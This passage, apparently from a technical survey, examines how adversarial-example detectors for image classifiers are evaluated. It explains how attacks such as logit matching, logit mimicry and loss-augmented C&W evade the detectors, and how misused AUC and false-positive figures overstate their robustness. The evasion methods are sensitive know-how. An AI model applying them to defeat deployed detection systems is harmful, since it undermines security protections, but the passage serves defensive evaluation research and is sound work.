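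Their results weaken the claim that adversarial and clean images are statistically indistinguishable, but they do not justify the original inference. All six attacks target only the classifier, and an attacker who knows that the test uses hidden activations can try to control those too. Researchers are still working on both detection and evasion. *USAD* (2026) proposes an uncertainty-aware statistical detector and cites a paper on generating adversarial examples that evade statistical detectors.

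### Border pixels on MNIST

A trace can also come from the dataset. The best-documented case is a detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It represents each image by its coefficients on the principal components of the training images, ordered from most to least variation, and divides each coefficient by its standard deviation in the training data. It uses only the last coefficients, numbers 700 to 784 for MNIST, and flags an image if these vary too much.

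The reported AUC against the fast gradient sign attack was 1.00 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Against a simple iterative attack, it was 1.00 on MNIST and about 0.93 on the other two. On MNIST, every fast gradient sign image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average clean image.

Carlini and Wagner traced this large signal to how MNIST was made. Each digit sits in the middle of a larger black square, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mostly of these border pixels. In the training set, the last 74 components together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Typical attacks aren't designed to leave the border unchanged, so they make some of those pixels slightly gray.

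Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies this tiny change. If a component has a standard deviation of $10^{-10}$ and an attack shifts it by 0.039, the step size that Hendrycks and Gimpel used for fast gradient sign, the resulting coefficient is 390 million. The detector had in effect learned that MNIST digits have black borders, which does separate the two groups but has nothing to do with what makes an image adversarial.

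An attacker can avoid the problem by leaving the border pixels black. Carlini and Wagner used a more general attack that changes only the earlier principal components and leaves the later ones as they were. The resulting images still fooled the classifier, and the detector missed them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty for unusual scores to the attack loss. They failed to produce a single adversarial MNIST digit and took this as a sign that evasion was difficult.

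The black border explains only the MNIST result, because CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference when they tested for the effect on CIFAR-10 with C&W examples. The earlier CIFAR-10 result was most likely a trace of the attack. A step of 10/255 on all 3,072 numbers gives an $L_2$ distance of about 2.2, some thirteen times the average of 0.169 that C&W needed on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network. A change that size, spread over every pixel, is bound to show up in directions where ordinary photographs hardly vary. The detector's evaluation thus seems to contain both versions of the error, with a trace of the dataset mistaken for a general property on MNIST and a trace of the attack on CIFAR-10.

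Carlini and Wagner recommend testing on more than MNIST for this reason. But a second dataset would not have been enough to reveal the error here, since Hendrycks and Gimpel had used three. Finding it also required trying a different attack and asking what the unusual coefficients represented.

### Density in the last hidden layer

Raw pixels are a crude place to look for unnatural images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, looked instead at the last hidden layer of the classifier, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. They reasoned that an adversarial example may cross into the region of a wrong class but will not land among that class's real images. If the classifier gives $x$ the label $t$, their density score is

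$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(s) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, $h$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. A low score means that $x$ is far from the training images that share its label, and the detector rejects it.

Their evaluation was careful in some respects. They included images with random noise among the inputs that the detector should accept, to check that it was not reacting to just any change. They also used several attacks, including a version of C&W. The C&W examples had a lower density than the original image 98.4 percent of the time on MNIST and 92.4 percent of the time on CIFAR-10.

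Carlini and Wagner got nearly the opposite result on CIFAR-10. In their test, 80 percent of adversarial examples had a higher density than the original image, so they looked more natural by this measure, and no threshold can make such a score work. On MNIST, the detector did catch C&W examples from an attacker unaware of the detector.

Carlini and Wagner treated this as a difference between datasets and listed it among their reasons for not relying on MNIST. The dataset can't fully explain it, because Feinman and colleagues had also used CIFAR-10 and found the effect they expected. One important difference is the attack. Feinman and colleagues used the $L_0$ version of C&W, which changes few pixels but changes them a lot, and their examples lay at an average $L_2$ distance of 2.70 from the originals. Carlini and Wagner used the $L_2$ version, which needed about one-sixteenth of that distance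 on an unprotected network. The classifiers also differed, with accuracies of 82.6 and 91.5 percent on clean images. The two experiments do not show which of these differences reversed the result, but they do show that low density was not a general property of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

The reversal is less surprising given a weakness in the score, which compares an image with the class that the classifier assigned. After a successful attack, that is the wrong class. An attack gradually moves the image's activations away from the true class and toward the wrong one. Feinman and colleagues plotted this for a few MNIST digits and saw the density for the wrong class rise. They expected an attack to stop short of that class's real images, but the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require this.

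On MNIST, where the detector worked against unaware attackers, Carlini and Wagner beat it by adding a term to the C&W loss:

$$\max\big(-\log K(x') - m,\ 0\big),$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The term falls to zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training set. They first ran the ordinary attack and then used the result as the starting point for the new loss. This worked at an average distortion of 3.81, nearly twice what the attack needed without the detector. It was one of the largest increases that any of the ten detectors achieved. Their explanation is that the density score acts much like a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by the training images closest to it, and that earlier work had found a closely related kind of classifier to be fairly robust on MNIST.

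### A test based on noise

The point at which an attack stops can leave a detectable trace. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that if an attacker stops once the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50 percent, the result is easy to spot, because classifiers are usually more confident than that about clean images. Feinman and colleagues ran the same iterative attack on CIFAR-10 with two stopping rules and measured how much the classifier's output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. The output varied more than it did for the original images in 83.4 percent of examples when the attack stopped at the first wrong label, but in only 4.0 percent when it continued for a fixed number of steps.

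Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that can catch both kinds of example. They conjectured that common attacks produce changes that depend on the exact pixel values of the image, so that a little random noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back toward the true class. The detector adds noise to an input many times and checks whether any other class gains on the predicted one. If the classifier predicts $y$, and $i$ is another class, it computes

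$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big) - \big(z(x)_i - z(x)_y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the noise. It rejects the input if this value exceeds a threshold $\tau_{y,i}$ for any class $i$. Roth and colleagues also standardize the values for each pair of classes, which makes no difference to the argument here.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out why the test does so well against standard attacks by splitting the statistic into two parts:

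$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

The first part, $s_1$, is the negative of the predicted class's average lead over class $i$ under noise, so it is large and positive when noise tends to change the label. The second part, $s_2$, is the lead without noise, so it is large when the classifier is unusually confident. Their sum is the average amount by which noise reduces the lead.

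The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for different inputs, with a threshold of 3.

| Input | Lead before noise ($s_2$) | Average lead under noise | $s_1$ | $s_1 + s_2$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | −25 | 15 | Rejected |
| Minimum-distance attack | 0.5 | −6 | 6 | 6.5 | Rejected |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 34 | −34 | 6 | Rejected |

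PGD keeps increasing its loss until it has used all its steps, so it continues to raise the classifier's confidence long after the label has changed. This makes $s_2$ abnormally large. The minimum-distance version of C&W stops as soon as the wrong class is just ahead. Its $s_2$ is tiny, but the image is so close to the boundary that noise pushes it back, which makes $s_1$ large. On an ordinary photograph, the classifier is moderately confident and its prediction is fairly stable under noise. Neither attack produces a similar combination, because neither is designed to.

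Roth and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, their best network detected 99.1 percent of PGD examples while rejecting 0.2 percent of clean images. Varying the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference. A longer attack with the same loss leaves the same trace, so this consistency doesn't show that the detector is robust.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the defense and computed each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The detector still caught 71.4 percent of the examples at a false positive rate of 4.5 percent. Averaging over noise makes the label more stable and improves $s_1$, but the loss still rewards confidence, so $s_2$ remains far too large to evade the detector, as the last row of the table shows.

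Tramèr and colleagues found few warning signs in the paper, partly because it reported little beyond the detection rates. They suggest that this omission could itself count as a warning. Reporting $s_1$ and $s_2$ separately for each attack would have shown that PGD and C&W failed for different reasons, and that an example between the two extremes might pass.

### Matching the logits of a clean image

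Tramèr and colleagues looked for an adversarial example whose confidence and stability were both ordinary. The easiest way to get ordinary values is to copy them from a real image. To make an image $x$ look like class $t$ to the classifier, they picked a clean image $x_t$ of that class and used PGD to minimize

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

within the same budget of 8/255. A standard attack asks for the highest possible score for the wrong class. Logit matching asks for the same scores as those of a particular clean image, and the loss goes up again if the attack overshoots.

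This fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell from the claimed 71.4 percent to 17 percent. Roth and colleagues had also proposed a version of the detector that uses ten sources of noise and needs more computation. It did worse, catching only 10 percent. Each extra test can wrongly reject clean images, so the designers have to loosen all the thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed.

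Logit matching on its own deals with $s_2$ but does not guarantee that the logits still match when noise is added. Tramèr and colleagues therefore averaged the matching loss over random noise, much as Roth and colleagues had done with the ordinary loss. The detection rate fell to zero, below the detector's false positive rate on ordinary photographs.

The same technique works against many other detectors. Suppose a detector depends on the image only through some internal features $h(x)$, such as the logits or hidden-layer activations, so that $g(x) = q(h(x))$ for some function $q$. If an attacker can find an $x'$ with $h(x') = h(x_t)$, then $g(x') = g(x_t)$, so the detector gives the altered image the same score as the clean one. The attacker does not need to know $q$, as long as the detector accepts $x_t$.

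Real matches are only approximate, so a sensitive enough $q$ may still detect a difference. The attacker also has to match the features that the detector uses. Copying logits doesn't help against a detector that uses pixels, and a detector that adds noise requires a match under noise as well. Matching a hidden layer instead of the logits works against more detectors, because it fixes everything the network computes from that layer onward, but it is harder to achieve. Tramèr and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on "feature adversaries" and found it effective against several of the defenses they examined.

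### An independent attack and a retrained detector

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) also broke the noise test, in much the same way. They computed the average logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise. Their attack, logit mimicry, pushes an image's logits toward the two averages for the target class. It differs from logit matching mainly in copying a class average instead of a single image's logits.

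They also tried to improve the detector before attacking it, by training a small neural network to recognize adversarial examples from their logits with and without noise. This network could use any pattern in the logits, not just a shift toward another class. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5 percent false positive rate, for one of the four noise levels they tried. The first two attacks use the C&W loss within a fixed budget, set to produce high confidence.

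| Detector | C&W loss | C&W loss with noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise test | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| Network trained on logits | 100% | 93.5% | 1.6% |

The trained network was much better at catching the attack that accounts for noise, but no better at catching mimicry. A designer who read only the first two columns of results would have had good reason to think the new detector was a real improvement.

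Hosseini and colleagues next retrained the network on mimicry examples, and it caught 62.7 percent of them. So mimicry also leaves a trace, possibly because the attack pulls every image toward the same class average, while the logits of real images vary. They then added the detector's loss to the attack, and the detection rate dropped to 1.7 percent.

Finally, they repeated the contest for 25 rounds. In each round they attacked the current detector, then trained it further on 1,000 of the new adversarial examples and 1,000 clean images. The final detector caught 83.1 percent of ordinary mimicry examples. It caught 2.9 percent of the examples from a fresh attack aimed at it, at a false positive rate of 5 percent, which is worse than rejecting 5 percent of images at random.

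Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which comes from one classifier, one dataset and a detector with two hidden layers of 100 units each. A larger detector with more training data might have resisted new attacks for longer. But the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea of a common trace. If all adversarial examples shared a pattern in their logits that this network could learn, 25 rounds of training on new attacks should have helped the network learn it.

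The result could differ for a classifier whose logits are harder to control. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is hard to give one image the logits of another when the classifier has been trained to resist adversarial examples. They expect that logit matching would probably fail against the noise test on such a classifier, but leave open whether another attack would succeed.

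## Detection rates reported without a fixed false positive rate

Even when measured with a strong attack, a detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs the detector rejects at the same threshold, because a designer can raise any detection rate by lowering the threshold $\phi$. For example, the abstract of Grosse and colleagues' paper gives a detection rate above 80 percent without a false positive rate, although the paper reports one for MNIST.

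Accuracy combines the false positive and false negative rates into one number. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, an accuracy of 60 percent could mean that the detector catches 20 percent of attacks and rejects no clean images, or that it catches 90 percent of attacks and rejects 70 percent of clean images. Carlini and Wagner used the same 60 percent figure to argue that accuracy alone cannot show whether a detector is useful.

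Even a higher accuracy can leave the detection rate and false positive rate unclear. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) reported an average accuracy of 83.4 percent for a hidden-layer detector on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The test set had 5,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial images. If accuracy means the share of all 7,000 images that the detector classified correctly, it made about 1,160 errors. If all the errors were on clean images, the detector caught every attack at a false positive rate of 23 percent. If they were all missed attacks, it caught 42 percent of attacks with no false positives. A detector that accepted every image as clean would have scored 71 percent. The paper also plotted ROC curves, which separate the two kinds of error, and gave an AUC of 0.907.

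### What an AUC leaves open

The AUC summarizes a detector's performance across every threshold. A defender has to choose one threshold, and the AUC gives little information about how the detector performs there.

Suppose a detector scores 6 percent of clean inputs, perhaps blurred or badly lit photographs, above every adversarial example and the other 94 percent below all of them. A random adversarial example then outscores a random clean input 94 percent of the time, so the AUC is 0.94. If the defender can reject at most 5 percent of clean inputs, the threshold has to be above every adversarial example, and the detector catches none of them. At a false positive rate of 6 percent, it would catch them all.

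How much an AUC leaves open follows from the fact that an ROC curve never falls. Let $A$ be the AUC and $T(\alpha)$ the detection rate at a false positive rate of $\alpha$. To the left of $\alpha$ the curve is no higher than $T(\alpha)$, and to the right it is no higher than 1, so $A \le \alpha\, T(\alpha) + (1 - \alpha)$. To the right it is also no lower than $T(\alpha)$, so $A \ge (1 - \alpha)\, T(\alpha)$. Rearranging gives

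$$1 - \frac{1 - A}{\alpha} \;\le\; T(\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{A}{1 - \alpha}.$$

| AUC | Possible detection rate at 5% false positives | Possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0–53% | 0–51% |
| 0.94 | 0–99% | 0–95% |
| 0.99 | 80–100% | 0–100% |
| 0.999 | 98–100% | 90–100% |

An AUC of 0.94 is compatible with almost any detection rate at a 5 percent false positive rate, and even an AUC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee any detections at a 1 percent false positive rate. According to Bryniarski and colleagues, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector paper reported an AUC of 0.95 for the attack the detector handled worst. Based on that figure alone, the detector could miss every example of that attack at a 5 percent false positive rate.

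Real ROC curves are rarely as extreme as these limits, but some are very uneven. One case comes from membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. The statistics are the same as for a detector, with training examples in place of adversarial ones. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) examined a method that guesses "member" when the model's loss on an example is low. On an equal mix of CIFAR-10 members and non-members, the method was right 60 percent of the time. Yet it identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and did no better than chance at any rate below 20 percent. Its accuracy came from recognizing non-members, which does little to help an attacker find members.

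Two methods with the same AUC can also perform differently at low false positive rates. *ImpMIA*, a 2025 paper on membership inference, argues against average measures by comparing two attacks that both have an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10, one of which fails at these rates. The analogy with detectors is limited, because a privacy attacker succeeds by identifying a few members with confidence, whereas a defender needs to catch nearly every attack. A detector therefore needs a high detection rate as well as a low false positive rate.

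### When attacks are rare

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 inputs are attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent catches 95 of the attacks but also rejects 49,995 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. The base-rate fallacy is the error of overlooking how rare an event is when interpreting a test for it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the idea to systems that detect computer break-ins and argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance.

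The table shows how far the false positive rate would have to fall in this example, assuming the detector still catches 95 attacks at each rate. This assumption is generous because a detector usually catches fewer attacks when its threshold is stricter.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
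| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

A false positive rate of 0.01 percent is hard to measure. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the threshold would depend on a single clean image.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $T$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

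Researchers disagree about whether papers should report precision. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) use an artificial dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100 to show that a detector can have an excellent-looking ROC curve but poor precision. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that even results at false positive rates of 1 percent or below do not account for how few examples are members. Carlini and colleagues prefer the ROC curve because the proportion of positives, $\pi$, may be unknown. This argument is strong for adversarial examples because attackers decide how often to attack. A paper that reports the true positive rate $T$ and the false positive rate $F$ at the same threshold lets readers calculate the precision for whatever $\pi$ they expect.

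### Combining weak tests

When a detector combines several tests, its false positive rate depends heavily on how it combines them. Li and Li's detector is a cascade of simple classifiers in which each stage adds one more layer of the network. Carlini and Wagner describe it as accepting an image only if every stage accepts it. False positives accumulate in such a cascade. If five independent stages each reject 37 percent of clean inputs, only $0.63^5$, or about 10 percent, pass all five, so the cascade's false positive rate is about 90 percent.

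Carlini and Wagner's results follow this pattern. The first stage alone rejected 37 percent of clean images on MNIST and 40 percent on CIFAR-10, and the full cascade rejected 92 and 98 percent.

However, Li and Li's paper describes the opposite rule. An image leaves their cascade as soon as one stage judges it clean, and the cascade rejects only the images that every stage finds suspicious. The overall rates are then products of the rates at each stage:

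$$F = \prod_i f_i, \qquad T = \prod_i t_i.$$

The two papers also describe the first stage differently. Carlini and Wagner say it catches 80 percent of adversarial examples with no false positives. Li and Li wrote that it could identify more than 80 percent of normal images with 100 percent precision, which means that none of the images it labeled normal were adversarial.

Under Li and Li's rule, a cascade can't reject more clean images than its first stage does, so if the first stage rejects 37 percent of them, the full cascade can't reject 92 percent. Carlini and Wagner's figures for the full cascade therefore seem to describe a different detector from the one Li and Li proposed.

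This does little to help the original detector. With five independent stages as weak as the MNIST first stage, Li and Li's rule would bring the false positive rate down to 0.7 percent, but the detection rate would be only 9 percent. Even without assuming independence, the cascade could not catch more than the 62 percent that its first stage caught. Li and Li set their thresholds to favor detection, at 97 percent for AlexNet. With a threshold like that, the first stage would catch more C&W examples, but it would also reject more than 37 percent of clean digits. Carlini and Wagner did not publish separate results for the later stages, so we don't know how well a faithful rebuild would perform.

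The two trained detectors that caught about 98 percent of C&W examples on MNIST had to reject 40 percent of clean images on CIFAR-10 to catch 70 percent of attacks. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 91.5 percent of clean images correctly. If the detectors rejected correctly and incorrectly labeled images at the same rate, a user would receive a correct label for only about 55 percent of clean images.

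Carlini and Wagner considered this a failure in itself, before any attempt to evade the detectors, but added that neither group had claimed its detector worked on CIFAR-10. That is true of Grosse and colleagues, but Gong and colleagues had reported high accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their own adversarial examples.

### Fixing the false positive rate first

It is better to set the threshold using clean inputs alone and then run the attacks. For a false positive rate of $N$ percent, the evaluator picks the threshold $\phi_N$ that $N$ percent of clean inputs exceed. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at 1 percent false positives, and preferably the whole ROC curve. In a later checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also ask for an ROC curve for any defense that rejects inputs, and list this among the items that could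 invalidate a paper's claims if neglected.

Bryniarski and colleagues measure the attacker's success instead. Their attack success rate at $N$, or SR@N, is the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false positive rate is $N$ percent:

$$\mathrm{SR@}N = \Pr\big[f(x') = t \ \text{ and } \ g(x') \le \phi_N\big].$$

An SR@5 of 94 percent means that 94 percent of the attacks fooled the classifier and the detector with the same image. It could be that 94 percent of the altered images got the target label and the detector caught none of those, that all of them got the target label and the detector caught 6 percent, or something in between. A high SR@N is bad for the defender, unlike a high detection rate.

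"Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent" reports SR@5 and SR@50, the attack's success rates when the detector's false positive rate is set to 5 and 50 percent. It uses 5 percent because many earlier detector papers did, and 50 percent as an extreme upper limit, since rejecting half of all clean inputs would halve the classifier's accuracy. The best false positive rate to use depends on whether the claim is for a defense or an attack. Allowing more false positives makes detection easier, so a good detection rate at 1 percent is stronger evidence for a defense than the same rate at 5 percent, and a detection rate reported only at 50 percent describes a detector nobody could use. For the same reason, an attack is most convincing when it succeeds at 50 percent.

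Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors at the standard $L_\infty$ budget. Their best attack on each had a success rate of 100 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate (SR@5) and between 62 and 98 percent at a 50 percent false positive rate (SR@50). The paper is inconsistent about the honeypot defense, for which the text gives an SR@50 above 99.9 percent but the table gives 92 or 93 percent, depending on the budget. The honeypot detector's ROC curve rises above chance only beyond a false positive rate of 70 percent, which the paper calls "completely unusable in practice".

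### How many false positives can a system bear?

No single false positive rate suits every system, because the harm a false positive does depends on what happens to the rejected input. If a photo album leaves one picture in a hundred unlabeled, the missing labels are a minor nuisance. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would produce one or two false alarms every second at a rate of 5 percent. The 2019 checklist notes that if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable.

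Li and Li offer a way to make this choice explicit. Let $p$ be the probability that an input is adversarial, given everything the system has measured about it, and $r$ the probability that the classifier mislabels it if it is clean. Let $c_{\text{adv}}$ be the expected cost of labeling an adversarial input, and $c_{\text{rej}}$ the cost of rejecting any input, where an ordinary mistake costs 1. The system should return a label when

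$$(1 - p)\, r + p\, c_{\text{adv}} < c_{\text{rej}},$$

and reject the input otherwise.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 percent of ordinary inputs, and we assign a loss of 0.2 to each rejection and 1 to each mislabeled input, adversarial or not. The system should then reject an input only if the probability that it is adversarial is above about 0.16. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, an alarm must multiply the odds of an attack by about 1,900 to reach that threshold. An alarm from a detector with 95 percent detection and 5 percent false positives multiplies them by only 19. But if a successful attack carries 100 times the loss of an ordinary mistake, the required factor falls to about 15, and the detector becomes worth using. A false positive rate of 5 percent can therefore be reasonable even when almost every alarm is false. However, the factor of 19 holds only for the attack that produced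 the 95 percent detection rate, and an adaptive attack could reduce it to zero.

Some false positives don't reduce accuracy, because the classifier would have mislabeled those images anyway. *A Few Large Shifts*, a 2025 paper on a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers, gives an example. Its CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labels 92.49 percent of clean images without the detector and 88.70 percent with the detector set to 5 percent false positives. Accuracy falls by 3.79 percentage points rather than 5, so the classifier would have mislabeled about a quarter of the rejected clean images.

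A false positive rate measured in the laboratory may also change in use. Arp and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on test data for a network intrusion detector may give different results on real traffic, which is more varied. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a related problem in particle physics with an adversarial example detector trained only on simulated events. The detector accepted around 80 percent of clean events at high thresholds and flagged some real, unaltered events as adversarial. The 2019 checklist notes that some systems must still label noisy images correctly, so the clean test set for those systems should also include such images.

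### Thresholds tuned on the test attacks

A paper can report both error rates and still mislead if the designer picked the threshold after seeing the attack results. Arp and colleagues list this as a common mistake in security research. For detectors, the results are most misleading when the designer picks a new threshold for each attack. The table uses invented numbers for one detector and two attacks.

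| False positive rate | Attack A missed | Attack B missed | Total error, attack A | Total error, attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 60% | 4% | 62% |
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 21% | 30% |

A designer who minimizes the total error separately for each attack reports errors of 4 and 30 percent, but no single threshold gives both. At the strict threshold, the detector misses most of attack B, and at the loose one, it rejects a fifth of all clean inputs. A deployed detector has to use one threshold for every input because the defender doesn't know which attack, if any, produced it.

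*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) picks the false positive rate for its results table by minimizing the sum of false positives, missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error. This sum is a reasonable estimate of total risk, and the paper took it from an early version of *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022). But if the minimum is taken separately for each attack, the figures in the table may come from different thresholds, and so in effect from several different detectors.

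Arp and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on a separate validation set, which for a detector can consist entirely of clean images. The evaluator then keeps the threshold fixed while running attacks designed to score below it.

### Comparing detectors by AUC

*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* defends the AUC as a way to compare detectors, and it does let researchers compare designs without agreeing on a false positive rate. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the AUC ranks them correctly at every false positive rate. If the curves cross, the detector with the higher AUC may be worse at any false positive rate a defender could accept.

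Several papers focus on the part of the ROC curve where false positive rates are low. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a detector based on how much each part of an image contributes to its label, plots false positive rates from 0 to 20 percent separately from the full curves. Carlini and colleagues recommend a logarithmic scale to make differences at very low rates visible. *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on membership inference, reports a partial AUC that covers only low false positive rates, along with the success rate at fixed points. It argues that the partial AUC is more stable because it summarizes a range. It includes the full AUC only as a supplement, for comparison with earlier work.

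A low AUC can also be informative, because a detector with an AUC of 0.5 or less under attack catches at most 53 percent of those attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent. It may still catch some of them, which is one reason to report SR@5 as well.

A paper that reports only an AUC is also harder to check. When Tramèr surveyed detectors to see what their results implied, he mostly chose papers that reported either both error rates at a fixed threshold or a full ROC curve, because he could not derive a useful bound on the risk from a single AUC.

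## Adaptive attacks that optimize the wrong objective

By 2019, most designers attacked their own detectors, but some used an attack loss that can reach its highest value without the attack succeeding. When an attack fails for this reason, the designers credit the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. For a targeted attack on a classifier with a detector, one consistent loss is

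$$L(x', t) = \min\Big(z(x')_t - \max_{i \ne t} z(x')_i,\ \ \phi - g(x')\Big).$$

The first part is the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and the second is how far the image's suspicion score is below the detector's threshold. Apart from exact ties, $L$ is positive only when $x'$ fools both the classifier and the detector. An attacker who finds the maximum of $L$ within the budget therefore finds a successful attack if one exists.

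Adding the two parts, instead of taking the smaller, breaks this property because a failed attack can have a larger sum than a successful one. An image whose target class leads by 20 but whose detector score is 5 above the threshold has a sum of 15, even though the detector catches it. An image that succeeds with a lead of 2 and a detector score 1 below the threshold has a sum of only 3. Carlini and Wagner's combined function $G$ avoids this problem.

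With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can return a failed attack. Extra steps and restarts don't help, and the loss may converge, which can be mistaken for evidence that the attack was thorough. A loss that is merely hard to optimize is a different problem. Carlini and Wagner got poor results with cross-entropy because its gradient varied so much in size, which a better search could have overcome. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) similarly separates failures caused by the loss and model from failures of the search, such as returning the last image tried when an earlier one had succeeded. Its first category concerns uninformative gradients, though, and an inconsistent loss can have informative ones.

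Maximizing cross-entropy can also fail to produce misclassified images, as Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) show for untargeted attacks in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Suppose that, with ten classes, one altered image gets a probability of 0.11 for the true class, 0.09 for another class and 0.10 for each of the rest. The classifier still labels it correctly, and its cross-entropy loss is 2.21. A second altered image gets 0.49 for the true class and 0.51 for a wrong one. This image is an adversarial example, but its loss is only 0.71, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy ranks the first image higher.

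The choice of loss seldom matters much for a classifier alone. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019), cross-entropy and the margin loss (the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit) performed about equally well on most models. The error is easier to make with a detector because the attacker has to combine two goals. Tramèr and colleagues list consistency as a theme for five of the thirteen defenses they study, and four of those five can reject inputs.

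### A detector for each class

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019; later retitled *GAT*) trains a separate detector for each class. The dog detector, for example, learns to give high scores to clean pictures of dogs and low scores to pictures of anything else, even when PGD has altered those pictures to raise their scores. Let $h_i(x)$ be the score that the detector for class $i$ gives to image $x$.

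They used these detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the system accepts the image if that label's detector gives it a score of at least $\tau$. The generative version uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below $\tau$.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to withstand their attacks because it was simple and its designers had tested the individual detectors thoroughly. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 40 to 500 PGD steps reduced the first detector's AUC only from 0.923 to 0.920. The weakness in the evaluation was the loss used to attack the whole system.

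For the integrated version, the attack maximized

$$L(x', y) = \begin{cases} \max_{i \ne y} z(x')_i - z(x')_y & \text{if } f(x') = y, \\ \max_{i \ne y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The attack first makes the classifier choose a wrong label. It then raises the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes, although the system uses only the detector for the chosen label. The table shows two hypothetical results for an altered picture of a cat, with $\tau = 0$.

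| Classifier's label | Dog detector | Truck detector | Published loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −6 | 3 | 3 | Rejected |
| Dog | 1 | −4 | 1 | Accepted with the wrong label |

The first image scores better under this loss, but its perturbation budget was used to raise a truck-detector score that the system ignores. Yin and colleagues had first tried a version of $G$, but the search tended to get stuck, with the classifier's label flipping back and forth while the detector score stayed low. That version also used the highest score from any wrong class's detector, so it had the same flaw.

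The attack on the generative version maximized $\max_{i \ne y} h_i(x')$. Suppose the cat, dog and truck detectors give a cat image scores of 5, 2 and 1. Adding 10 to each score raises the loss from 2 to 12, but the cat detector's score is still the highest, so the label is still correct. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could therefore keep increasing this loss without causing an error.

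Yin and colleagues had compared this loss with cross-entropy and the C&W loss on CIFAR-10. The two standard losses did better only when the detector's false positive rate was below 10 percent. This is expected, because a lenient threshold is easy to pass, so the attack mainly has to change the label, which the published loss does not directly reward. Defenders are most likely to use the detector at these low false positive rates, so the comparison was a reason to distrust the main results at those rates.

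### The corrected attack

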